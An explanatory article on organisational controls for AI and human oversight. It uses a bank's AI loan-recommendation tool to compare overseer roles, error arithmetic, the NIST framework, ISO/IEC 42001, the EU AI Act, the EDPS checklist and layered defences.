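# Human oversight and other organisational controls for AI: what is required, what is adopted and what works

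## Organisational controls and the place of human oversight

Organisational controls for artificial intelligence (AI) are the standing measures that a company, public agency or other body takes to make harm from its AI systems less likely or less severe. They range from written rules about who may use a system to tests of how often it fails. The best known is human oversight, in which people monitor a running system or its outputs and have the power to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it heavily, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the safeguard behind every legal regime for automated decisions. Human oversight is only one part of how an organisation manages risk. Many of the ideas for judging risk management as a whole come from accounting and auditing and predate current AI systems.

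### Risk and the five families of control

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and a control is meant to reduce one or both. No control removes all risk. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, sets the aim at "reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance". Its reasons include human error, poor judgement, managers overriding controls, and collusion between employees.

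Suppose a bank buys an AI tool from a software company to read loan applications and recommend which ones to accept. The European Union's AI Act calls the software company the provider and the bank, which uses the tool under its own authority, the deployer. The tool can recommend lending to someone who will default or rejecting someone who would have repaid, and it may make the second mistake more often for some groups than for others. The bank can use five kinds of control.

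Most guidance puts policies first. The bank writes down that staff may use the tool for personal loans but not for mortgages, and that nobody may enter health data into it. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, recommends an acceptable use policy of this kind. COSO adds that organisations will have to revisit their AI procedures more often than others because the systems change so quickly.

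Defined roles establish who is responsible for what. COSO recommends that every tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for what it does. At the bank, the head of consumer credit might own the loan tool and be able to switch it off. COSO also recommends separating the people who configure a system from the people who approve its outputs, so that nobody can loosen a setting and then approve the results.

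Risk measurement quantifies the tool's failures. Before launch, the bank runs the tool on several thousand old applications and compares its recommendations with whether the borrowers repaid. After launch, it tracks defaults every month. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so even careful measurement misses most wrongful rejections.

Human oversight, in this example, is the loan officer who looks at the tool's recommendations and can overturn them.

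Review cycles are a check on the other controls. Each quarter, reviewers ask whether the policy still fits the current version of the tool and whether officers still read the files. After a failure, they look for the cause. COSO recommends both continuous monitoring and periodic deeper reviews, because day-to-day monitoring can miss a slow decline in accuracy.

The families of controls depend on one another. An officer who has no policy to follow has no agreed standard for what counts as a wrong recommendation, and nobody knows how many errors go undetected unless risk is measured. COSO and GAO divide controls differently, into control environment, risk assessment, control activities, communication and monitoring, but GAO also holds that if one component fails, the system as a whole cannot count as effective.

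### Three positions for an overseer

The bank's loan officer can oversee the tool in one of three ways. The officer can approve each decision before it takes effect. The officer can watch while the tool's decisions take effect by default, and step in when something looks wrong. Or the officer can check a sample afterwards, such as fifty of last month's decisions.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approvers from watchers by what happens if the human does nothing. An approver is a "gate", because the process produces no decision without the approver's contribution. A watcher is a "switch", because the process runs without the watcher, who can still prevent, change or override the decision. An older and influential scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human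 a limited time to veto. But if the loan officer is absent, the bank issues no loans at level five and every loan the tool recommends at level six.

The role of the officer who checks afterwards depends on whether a correction can still arrive before the decision takes effect. If the bank holds its decisions overnight and the officer reads the batch before the letters go out, Baum and Laux count that as real-time oversight with a delay. Once the letters have gone out, the officer can only improve future decisions or try to repair past ones.

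Each position has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving every output gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Watching keeps the process fast but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Reviewing performance in aggregate scales well but detects harm to individuals late. The work advises combining the positions according to the stakes. In an example of this from COSO, an AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction, matches accounting records. It posts an entry by itself only when its confidence passes a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. It queues everything else for a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a written record and a sample check afterwards.

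A bank could use almost the same design for small loans. Whoever sets the threshold would then decide which applications a human sees, and so would probably influence outcomes more than any single loan officer.

Baum and Laux also argue that a person who only approves outputs is part of the process rather than its overseer. They accept that one person may hold both roles, but say that the roles then conflict and the person becomes prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their definition of oversight seems too strict. A loan officer who has the time, information and authority to refuse a recommendation is monitoring and correcting outputs, which is what most people mean by oversight. Baum and Laux are right, however, that an officer who has none of these is not an overseer.

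A human signature may not settle the legal position either. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if a person signs the loan afterwards.

### What different authors mean by oversight

All three positions belong to run time, when the tool is operating on real applications. Other people at the bank made earlier decisions, such as whether to buy the tool and which loans to use it for. The board and the banking regulator supervise from above; the board receives a quarterly report, and the regulator may inspect. Writers call all of this "oversight", so readers can mistake evidence about boards for evidence about loan officers.

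Several research groups keep the narrow meaning. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, note that institutions as well as individuals can carry out oversight, and that it can happen at design time, run time or inspection time. Their own study concerns individuals at run time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates human oversight from design reviews, audits and organisational governance. It adds that the distinction is less clear for AI agents, which can act too fast for anyone to follow, so effective supervision shifts to the instructions people give beforehand and the inspection they do afterwards. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as a form of run-time involvement if people inspect the results and revise the limits, but they classify a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

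Researchers disagree even about the narrow meaning. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. They exclude monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions, even when the same person does them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include both in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework has a real-time layer for single outputs, a systemic layer in which developers watch for declining performance and retrain the model, and a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. An analyst at the bank who notices rising defaults and asks for retraining is therefore doing human oversight under Gaube and colleagues' framework, but risk measurement under Sterz and colleagues' definition.

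*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) departs furthest from the other definitions. It reserves "control" for operational measures before or during use, and "oversight" mostly for what happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. Under these definitions, an officer who must approve every loan exercises control, while a board reading a report exercises oversight. Manheim and Homewood also count red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail before release, as oversight. The distinction depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example of a factory line, a quality inspector is either part of the production system or an outside check on it, depending on how management describes the arrangement. GAO's usage is closer to theirs, since its "oversight body" supervises an organisation's management.

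### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, and a detective control finds it afterwards. GAO recognises only these two and treats correction as part of detection. Becker, an accountancy training firm, lists corrective controls separately in its summary of COSO's advice. The separate label is useful because finding out that the bank wrongly rejected an applicant does not help that person until somebody reopens the file. Correction can also change the process that produced the error, for instance when the bank adjusts the tool's settings after a run of bad rejections.

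Human oversight can fall under more than one of these types. Having an officer approve each loan is a preventive control. Reviewing a monthly sample is a detective one, and its value depends on how quickly someone acts on the findings. The officer who watches may provide either type, depending on whether they intervene in time. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because it considers them generally the most cost-efficient use of resources.

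Many preventive controls need no human judgement when they operate. The bank can program its payment system to refuse any loan above €20,000 that comes from the tool. It makes sense to compare human oversight with such technical controls, because an organisation with a limited budget often has to choose between them. GAO considers automated controls generally more efficient than manual ones, and more reliable because they are less open to human error. An overseer should therefore add something that a cheaper fixed limit would not. If a bank introduces both at once and its losses fall, someone has to work out which was responsible.

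Manheim and Homewood explain that technical controls are limited because somebody must be able to state in advance what the system may and may not do. It is easy to state a ceiling of €20,000, but much harder to write a rule that recognises a self-employed applicant whose income dipped during an illness. People might judge such unusual cases better than the machine, though Sterz and colleagues report this as one of the hopes behind human oversight, not as an established finding. GAO's remark about reliability also fits fixed rules better than a second AI model checking the first, an option COSO suggests, since the second model can be wrong as well.

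### Three levels of success

An organisation can succeed with a control at three levels, by having it, by operating it as intended and by reducing harm with it. GAO sets tests for the first two, which an organisation's own managers apply. They ask whether the organisation has the control and has put it into use, and whether people applied it at the relevant times, consistently and as designed. Operation also fails if the person performing the control lacks the authority or competence to do it well. A badly designed control can pass these tests and still miss its objective, so harm reduction needs to be judged separately. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe.

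At the bank, oversight exists if there is a written procedure and an officer whose job is to follow it. Whether it operates can be checked against the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The officer needs causal power, so that an override changes the decision. The officer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or the workplace ignores objections by default. The officer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a bad recommendation and respond to it. The other two conditions are self-control, which the officer can lose if the job is too dull to hold their attention, and fitting intentions, meaning that the officer wants to reduce the risk. Where these conditions are missing, Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm but lack the means to prevent it.

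Harm reduction is harder to establish, because overseers make mistakes too. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer detects and corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the officer corrects 40 of the wrong ones (a catch rate of 40%) and overturns 45 of the 900 right ones (a false override rate of 5%), the bank ends up with 60 + 45 = 105 wrong decisions, five more than it would have had without the officer's review.

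In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, an overseer reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

With the bank's figures, *f* has to stay below about 4.4%. If the tool improves until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, and the officer still catches 40% of those, *f* has to stay below about 0.8%. The officer therefore has less room for error when the tool is more accurate. The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. A bank would weight them differently if a default cost it far more than a lost customer, and the rejected applicant might also weight them differently.

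Manheim and Homewood suggest a simpler measure for organisations that have nothing better, which is to multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If officers see half of all cases, spot 60% of the errors in them and correct 90% of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, which is in effect the catch rate for the whole process. The measure omits false overrides, so an overseer could score highly and still do more harm than good.

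Different kinds of evidence show different things about a control. Surveys can show that organisations say they have it. An audit can confirm that it exists and, if the auditor tests actual cases, that it operates. Experiments can measure catch rates and false override rates directly, but they usually take place in artificial conditions and measure errors rather than harm. Data from working systems can show a reduction in harm if there is a fair comparison, such as similar branches without the control. Incident investigations can trace how a control failed, but they cannot show how often the same control worked because they start from failures.

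## What frameworks, standards and laws require

Laws, standards and frameworks set out what organisations are expected to do about AI, but they are not evidence that doing it reduces harm. A bank with an AI loan tool has three main schemes to consider: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Union's AI Act.

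*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes the three by what they govern. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but it sets requirements for how the whole organisation runs, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The AI Act is binding law on particular AI systems and the companies that make, sell or use them. Consultants often publish tables that match the clauses of one scheme to those of another, and Dhiman warns that these make the schemes look interchangeable when they are not. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself mean that a bank complies with the Act.

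### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to one system at a time. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, and the organisation decides how to reach them.

Under Govern, the bank writes its AI policies, decides how much risk it will accept and keeps a list of the AI systems it uses. Govern 2.1 calls for the bank to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and to make them clear to staff. For the loan tool, that could be a single page that names the head of consumer credit as owner and lists whom loan officers should call when the recommendations look odd. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define who does what when people and AI systems work together. The bank's policy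 would state whether its officers approve each loan, watch the tool run or check a sample afterwards.

In Map, the bank describes the tool's setting: what the tool is for, whom it affects, what it cannot do and what harm its mistakes would do. Under item Map 3.5, the bank should define, assess and document its human oversight processes in line with the policies it wrote under Govern. A written procedure is not enough, because "assess" means that somebody has to examine whether the process is any good. The item sets no method or pass mark, so a bank could satisfy it with either a careful experiment or a meeting. By the end of Map, the bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the tool.

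Under Measure, the bank chooses metrics, tests the tool before launch and at intervals afterwards, and records the results and anything it could not measure. NIST lists seven characteristics to test for, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness. For the loan tool, the main output would be a report on error rates for each group of applicants. People who did not build the system should take part in these assessments.

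Under Manage, the bank uses the results to rank the risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also needs a working way to override or switch off a tool that no longer performs as intended, and someone responsible for doing so (Manage 2.4). The bank documents this in a risk register, a treatment plan, a shutdown procedure and a record of incidents.

Several of the framework's functions include human oversight, but always as one item among many. The framework contains no instruction for the bank to redesign a poor tool before hiring people to check it.

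NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as "being revised", and the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The items on roles and oversight don't cover any of those subjects. The effect on the fairness items is harder to predict, because testing a loan tool for bias is closely related to those terms but doesn't depend on them. Version 1.0 is still available, as is a 2024 supplement on generative AI that, by Dhiman's count, covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than two hundred actions. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure.

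### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as the older ISO standards for quality and information security, so a bank already certified to one of those can reuse many of its document and audit processes.

In the planning stage, top management sets an AI policy and assigns roles. The bank then assesses its risks and selects controls to treat them. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the bank writes a "statement of applicability" that explains which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The standard also calls for a separate impact assessment, in which the bank has to consider consequences for individuals, groups and society. For example, wrongly rejecting an applicant costs the bank some interest and may barely register as a business risk, but it may leave the applicant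 without the car they need to get to work.

"Do" means running the controls and keeping records that show they were run. "Check" means that the bank monitors how the system of controls performs, its internal auditors examine the system at planned intervals, and top management reviews the results. The auditors have to be impartial, so the head of consumer credit could not audit the loan tool.

The "Act" stage begins when someone finds a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. Suppose an internal auditor pulls forty loan files and finds that officers clicked "approve" within five seconds in eleven of them, although the bank's procedure requires officers to read the file. The bank must deal with those eleven cases, look for the cause, which might be a daily target that leaves no time for reading, and check whether the same thing is happening in other branches. After making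 a change, it must check that the change worked. ISO's review cycle is the most explicit of the three schemes.

The standard covers human oversight in its guidance on responsible use, though none of its 38 controls has human oversight as its title. The guidance suggests, among other measures, human reviewers with authority to override the system. A bank could probably conform with very little human review, as long as its risk assessment supported that choice.

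Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. As Dhiman points out, the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to law, contract or context, and a certificate covers the organisation's processes. It does not cover the loan tool's accuracy.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, so a loan tool that does this is high-risk whatever its measured error rate. If a software company supplies the tool to a bank, most of the duties fall on the company, as provider, and fewer fall on the bank, as deployer.

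**The provider's risk management.** *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the software company to run a risk management process for as long as the tool exists. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, update its estimates with data from tools in operation, and adopt measures against the risks. Before selling the tool, it must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This prevents the company from guaranteeing a pass by choosing its thresholds after it sees the results.

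Article 9 requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

In the case of the self-employed applicant whose income dipped during an illness, the software company would first try to fix the model, for instance by training it on more cases of irregular income. If some of the problem remained, it could stop the tool from scoring anyone with less than a year of steady income and send those files to a loan officer. It would also tell the bank, in the instructions, that the tool is less accurate for the self-employed, but it should not skip the earlier steps and go straight to this warning.

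The order is not absolute. An early draft of the Act required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final text requires only what is technically feasible and allows a remaining risk that someone judges acceptable. It sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design or technical information. If the bank gives each officer 400 files a day, the software company's risk management probably doesn't have to cover the resulting errors.

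**The provider's organisation.** *Article 17* requires the software company to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover test procedures and how often they are carried out, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The company can scale all of this to its size. If the bank built the loan tool itself, it would become the provider, but complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law would satisfy most of Article 17. The bank would still have to meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

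European standards bodies are writing a standard for Article 17 of the AI Act. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes a draft of 30 October 2025, prEN 18286, that translates the article into controls an organisation can implement and audit. The draft is separate from ISO/IEC 42001.

**Designing for oversight.** *Article 14* is the human oversight article, and it too is addressed mainly to the provider. The software company must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the oversight measures into the tool, or identify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. The loan officer must be able to:

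- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a recommendation;
- stop the tool safely.

The provider has to make these abilities possible. The article does not set the share of errors the officer must catch. For loans, it also does not specify whether the officer must approve each decision, watch the system as it runs or check a sample of decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities.

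Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements have been applied. Those requirements include Article 9 and the rules on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is mandatory for every high-risk system, but the drafters seem to have thought of it mostly as a way to deal with risks that the other requirements don't remove.

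*Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as deployer. It must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the tool, and it satisfies this duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

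Article 27 also requires a deployer of a credit scoring tool to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before putting the tool into use. The assessment includes a description of how the bank will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise. It is similar in substance to the ISO impact assessment, but is a legal requirement.

The division of labour between provider and bank is weak on automation bias. The provider must enable officers to remain aware of the bias, but the bank controls the conditions that make it worse, such as workload and pressure from managers. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between the two asymmetric. Article 26 requires the bank to give its overseers "necessary support", and a court could interpret that as including a duty about workload, but the text itself leaves the bank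 free to organise its own resources.

**When the duties apply.** None of the high-risk duties described above applies yet. For credit scoring, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them as follows.

| AI systems | Date from which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
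| AI in products that EU product safety law covers (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers said the rules were delayed because both the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were late.

Older systems in private hands may stay exempt for much longer. If the software company first sells the loan tool in the EU in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Because the exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, it would still cover an unchanged copy that the bank installed in 2029. The rule therefore favours vendors that avoid significant redesigns, which is odd for a law that requires continuous risk management.

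Regulation 2026/1744 also softened the AI literacy duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The AI Act therefore sets no firm standard of competence for the loan officer until Article 26 takes effect. Data protection law, the basis of the *SCHUFA* ruling, already limits fully automated lending decisions.

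### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The Act specifies what an overseer must be able to do but includes very little on how an organisation can tell whether its overseers do it. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, is far more detailed and applies to any automated decision system, with or without AI.

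The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines assumptions that organisations tend to make and that often turn out to be wrong. Some concern the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, which it does only if someone has designed it to recognise them. Others concern the overseers, who may not know when to step in or may not dare to. The paper distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person can monitor the system in substance, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes.

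One of its examples is a profiling system that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's category, which is the power Article 14 describes, but they could rarely use it. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

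In May 2026 the authority turned the paper into the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Many of its items seem to address the problems in the Polish case. Under the checklist, the task description should state explicitly that operators may override the system. Operators should also have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, and a formal mechanism should protect them from reprisals. With this authority, a loan officer at the bank who noticed that the tool had rejected every applicant from one postcode could stop it for everyone instead of overturning the rejections one at a time.

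Each operator should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while overseeing. The EDPS gives no figure for the maximum, but the bank could derive one from its own files. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, a seven-hour shift without breaks allows at most 42 loans. People who handle high-stakes or distressing decisions should also have "cool-down" periods. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on rights, more than one person should review the case independently, and the organisation should have a documented way to settle disagreements.

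The checklist recommends planting errors to keep people alert. Airport security already does this by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. The bank could slip known bad recommendations into an officer's queue, record how many the officer catches and how fast, and remove them before any letter goes out. This gives a direct but rough estimate of the catch rate. If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

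Auditors should examine a defined share of the decision logs (the EDPS gives 10% as an example), including both favourable and unfavourable decisions. Without the unfavourable ones, the bank would learn about bad loans but not about wrongful rejections. A random 10% sample is more likely to miss rare faults than widespread ones. It would miss every affected applicant about 4% of the time if a fault affected thirty people (0.9³⁰), and 59% of the time if it affected five (0.9⁵). The 2025 paper adds that sampling comes too late for people a decision has already harmed, and recommends checking a larger share of cases that are high-risk or in which the system has low confidence.

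Under the checklist, organisations should also record and analyse every override, set performance indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and report the results to management. An override rate is easy to collect but can mislead. The loan officer in the earlier example had an override rate of 8.5%, which a manager might take for healthy scepticism, but the officer introduced more errors than they corrected. The checklist has no separate indicator for wrong overrides. The bank would have to identify them by analysing the recorded overrides, which is possible for loans it granted but much harder for those it refused.

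The checklist says operators should practise on known failures, rotate between tasks and sometimes decide cases without the system to check that they still can. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for the root cause rather than simply blaming the operator. It should also review its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system, because old training may no longer fit. The checklist also recommends showing operators confidence scores and plain-language reasons. The 2025 paper was more guarded about this, citing research in which simple explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

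The checklist's firmest statement is that a system's frequent need for human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is a sign of deficient design. The EDPS says an organisation should not put such a system into production until it has properly mitigated the risks. The checklist does not define "frequent". The bank's officer overturned 85 recommendations in 1,000, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is too many. Managers may also respond to a rule like this by discouraging overrides to keep the count low, which is one more reason to plant errors and measure directly how many the reviewers catch.

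The EDPS calls the checklist a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance, and the bank has no duty to follow it. It is still the most concrete of these texts on how to run human oversight, and a bank preparing for Article 26 could borrow from it.

### Bank regulators, AI developers and US states

Well before the AI Act, bank supervisors addressed unreliable models through independent validation. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that each bank model should be validated by people who neither built it nor depend on its use, and who have enough expertise and standing to force changes. These validators examine the model's logic and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted a similar principle, which took effect in May 2024.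 Validation combines risk measurement with a separation of roles. For the loan tool, a second team would test the recommendations against real repayments, and could block the launch, before any loan officer uses the tool.

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have written their own safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under each, the company defines dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, tests new models for them, and requires stronger safeguards if a model has one. The frameworks rely mainly on testing, security and release decisions, and little on people checking individual outputs. Each company can change its own framework. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework,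 but leaves much of the content to them. A bank is affected only indirectly, if its loan tool runs on one of these models.

Some US states have tried to reward organisations for adopting a framework voluntarily. The clearest example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, under which a company accused of a violation could defend itself partly by showing that it followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a narrower defence. It can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. Such laws give companies a reason to adopt a framework even if nobody has shown that it makes their systems safer.

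### Where oversight ranks

The four most detailed texts place human oversight differently among the controls.

| Text | Legal force | What the bank would produce | Place of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Role descriptions, account of the tool's use, test results, risk register, shutdown procedure | One process among many, with no ranking |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, list of chosen controls, audit and review records | One option, which the bank adopts if its risk assessment calls for it |
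| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | As deployer: assigned overseers, monitoring, logs, notices to applicants, rights assessment | Mandatory, especially for risks that remain after other measures |
| EDPS checklist | Self-assessment for EU institutions | Override records, results of planted errors, log samples, workload limits | A complement to sound design, never a substitute |

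The difference would matter most if the bank bought a cheap, inaccurate tool and planned to have loan officers catch its mistakes. Under the NIST framework, the bank could document the plan, accept the remaining risk and use the tool. ISO/IEC 42001 would allow the same, though its audits and reviews might expose the problem later. Under the AI Act, the software company would have to show that it had first reduced the errors through design as far as technically feasible. The EDPS would tell the bank not to deploy the tool.

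The two European texts thus favour preventive controls, as GAO does. These controls also make oversight harder to do well. If design and testing have removed the common and obvious errors, the officer must find rare and subtle ones without overturning many correct recommendations. None of the four texts calls for the bank to check whether its officers correct more errors than they introduce.

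## Arguments about layered controls

Under the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, an organisation runs several controls at once. The usual argument for this is that every control sometimes fails, but a harm gets through only if all of them fail on the same case. This argument is sound but incomplete, because an extra check can also achieve very little or even increase the number of wrong decisions. Some critics of human oversight also argue that relying on it makes organisations less careful elsewhere.

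### Reason's model and the ranking of controls

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and the model directs attention to the whole system instead of the individual. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layering defences in this way, known as defence in depth, for general-purpose AI. It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. The report adds that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own.

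At the bank, the layers might be the software company's testing, the €20,000 limit in the payment system, the loan officer and the monthly sample check. These don't all protect against the same harm. The limit stops large bad loans but doesn't help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects. The bank has to count its layers separately for each harm, and may find that it has fewer against some harms than it thought.

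The assumption that holes occur at random also fits software poorly. If the tool underrates self-employed applicants, it will do so every day, and a fraudster who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly. The layers behind the tool help only if they can catch that particular fault.

In Reason's picture, the slices are equal, whereas workplace safety engineers rank their controls. The standard ranking is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Eliminating the hazard comes first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, then administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and last protective equipment. CDC ranks the first three higher because they work without much human action, while administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors.

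For the loan tool, elimination would mean not using AI for some kinds of loan, and substitution would mean buying a more accurate model. Code that sends every applicant with irregular income to a person would be an engineering control. The loan officer's review is an administrative control, the fourth of the five levels. Article 9 of the AI Act uses a similar order when it requires providers to try design changes first.

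The analogy isn't perfect. If a factory stops using a toxic solvent, nobody can inhale it, but if the bank stops using the tool, people will decide on the loans, and they make mistakes too. The hierarchy also ranks controls by general effectiveness and gives no numbers, so a careful review could still work better than a badly chosen technical limit.

### What a check fixes and what it spoils

Suppose the loan tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 4% of them, or 400, are wrong. A loan officer reviews them all, catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 9,600 correct recommendations. The officer fixes 200 errors but introduces 480, so the bank ends up with 680 wrong decisions instead of 400. If the officer overturns only 1% of the correct recommendations, the review introduces 96 errors and the total falls to 296.

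A review reduces errors only if it fixes more than it introduces, which in the earlier notation means *c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*). Here, the false override rate has to stay below about 2.1%.

An officer with a 5% false override rate introduces 2.4 errors for every error they fix. They might still be worth having, but only if the errors they fix are, on average, more than 2.4 times as harmful as the ones they introduce.

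Now suppose the bank tests the tool before release and the software company fixes the faults the test exposes, halving the error rate to 2%.

| Arrangement | Original errors left | New errors | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Officer, 5% false overrides | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| Officer, 1% false overrides | 200 | 96 | 296 |
| Test and repair | 200 | 0 | 200 |
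| Test and repair, then officer with 1% false overrides | 100 | 98 | 198 |

Testing does better than even the careful officer. It also makes the officer's review much less useful, where the careful officer removes a net 104 errors from the original tool but only two from the repaired one.

The bank still has reason to keep the officer after a good test, because a test on old applications can't reveal a fault that appears after launch, for instance when a recession changes who repays. If the error rate climbed back to 4%, the officer would be useful again. But the bank would have to pay the officer every day, and it can't just add the officer's benefit to the test's.

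### Checks that fail together

Setting aside false overrides for now, suppose the bank adds a second officer to check the original, unrepaired tool. The first officer catches 200 of the 400 errors. If the second catches half of the remaining 200, 100 are left. This requires the two officers to fail independently, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error.

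That is often unrealistic, because the errors the first officer missed tend to be the difficult ones. If the second officer catches only a fifth of them, 160 remain. The bank might not notice the problem from the second officer's record, because this officer could still catch 200 of the 400 errors when working alone. But 160 of those would be errors the first officer catches anyway.

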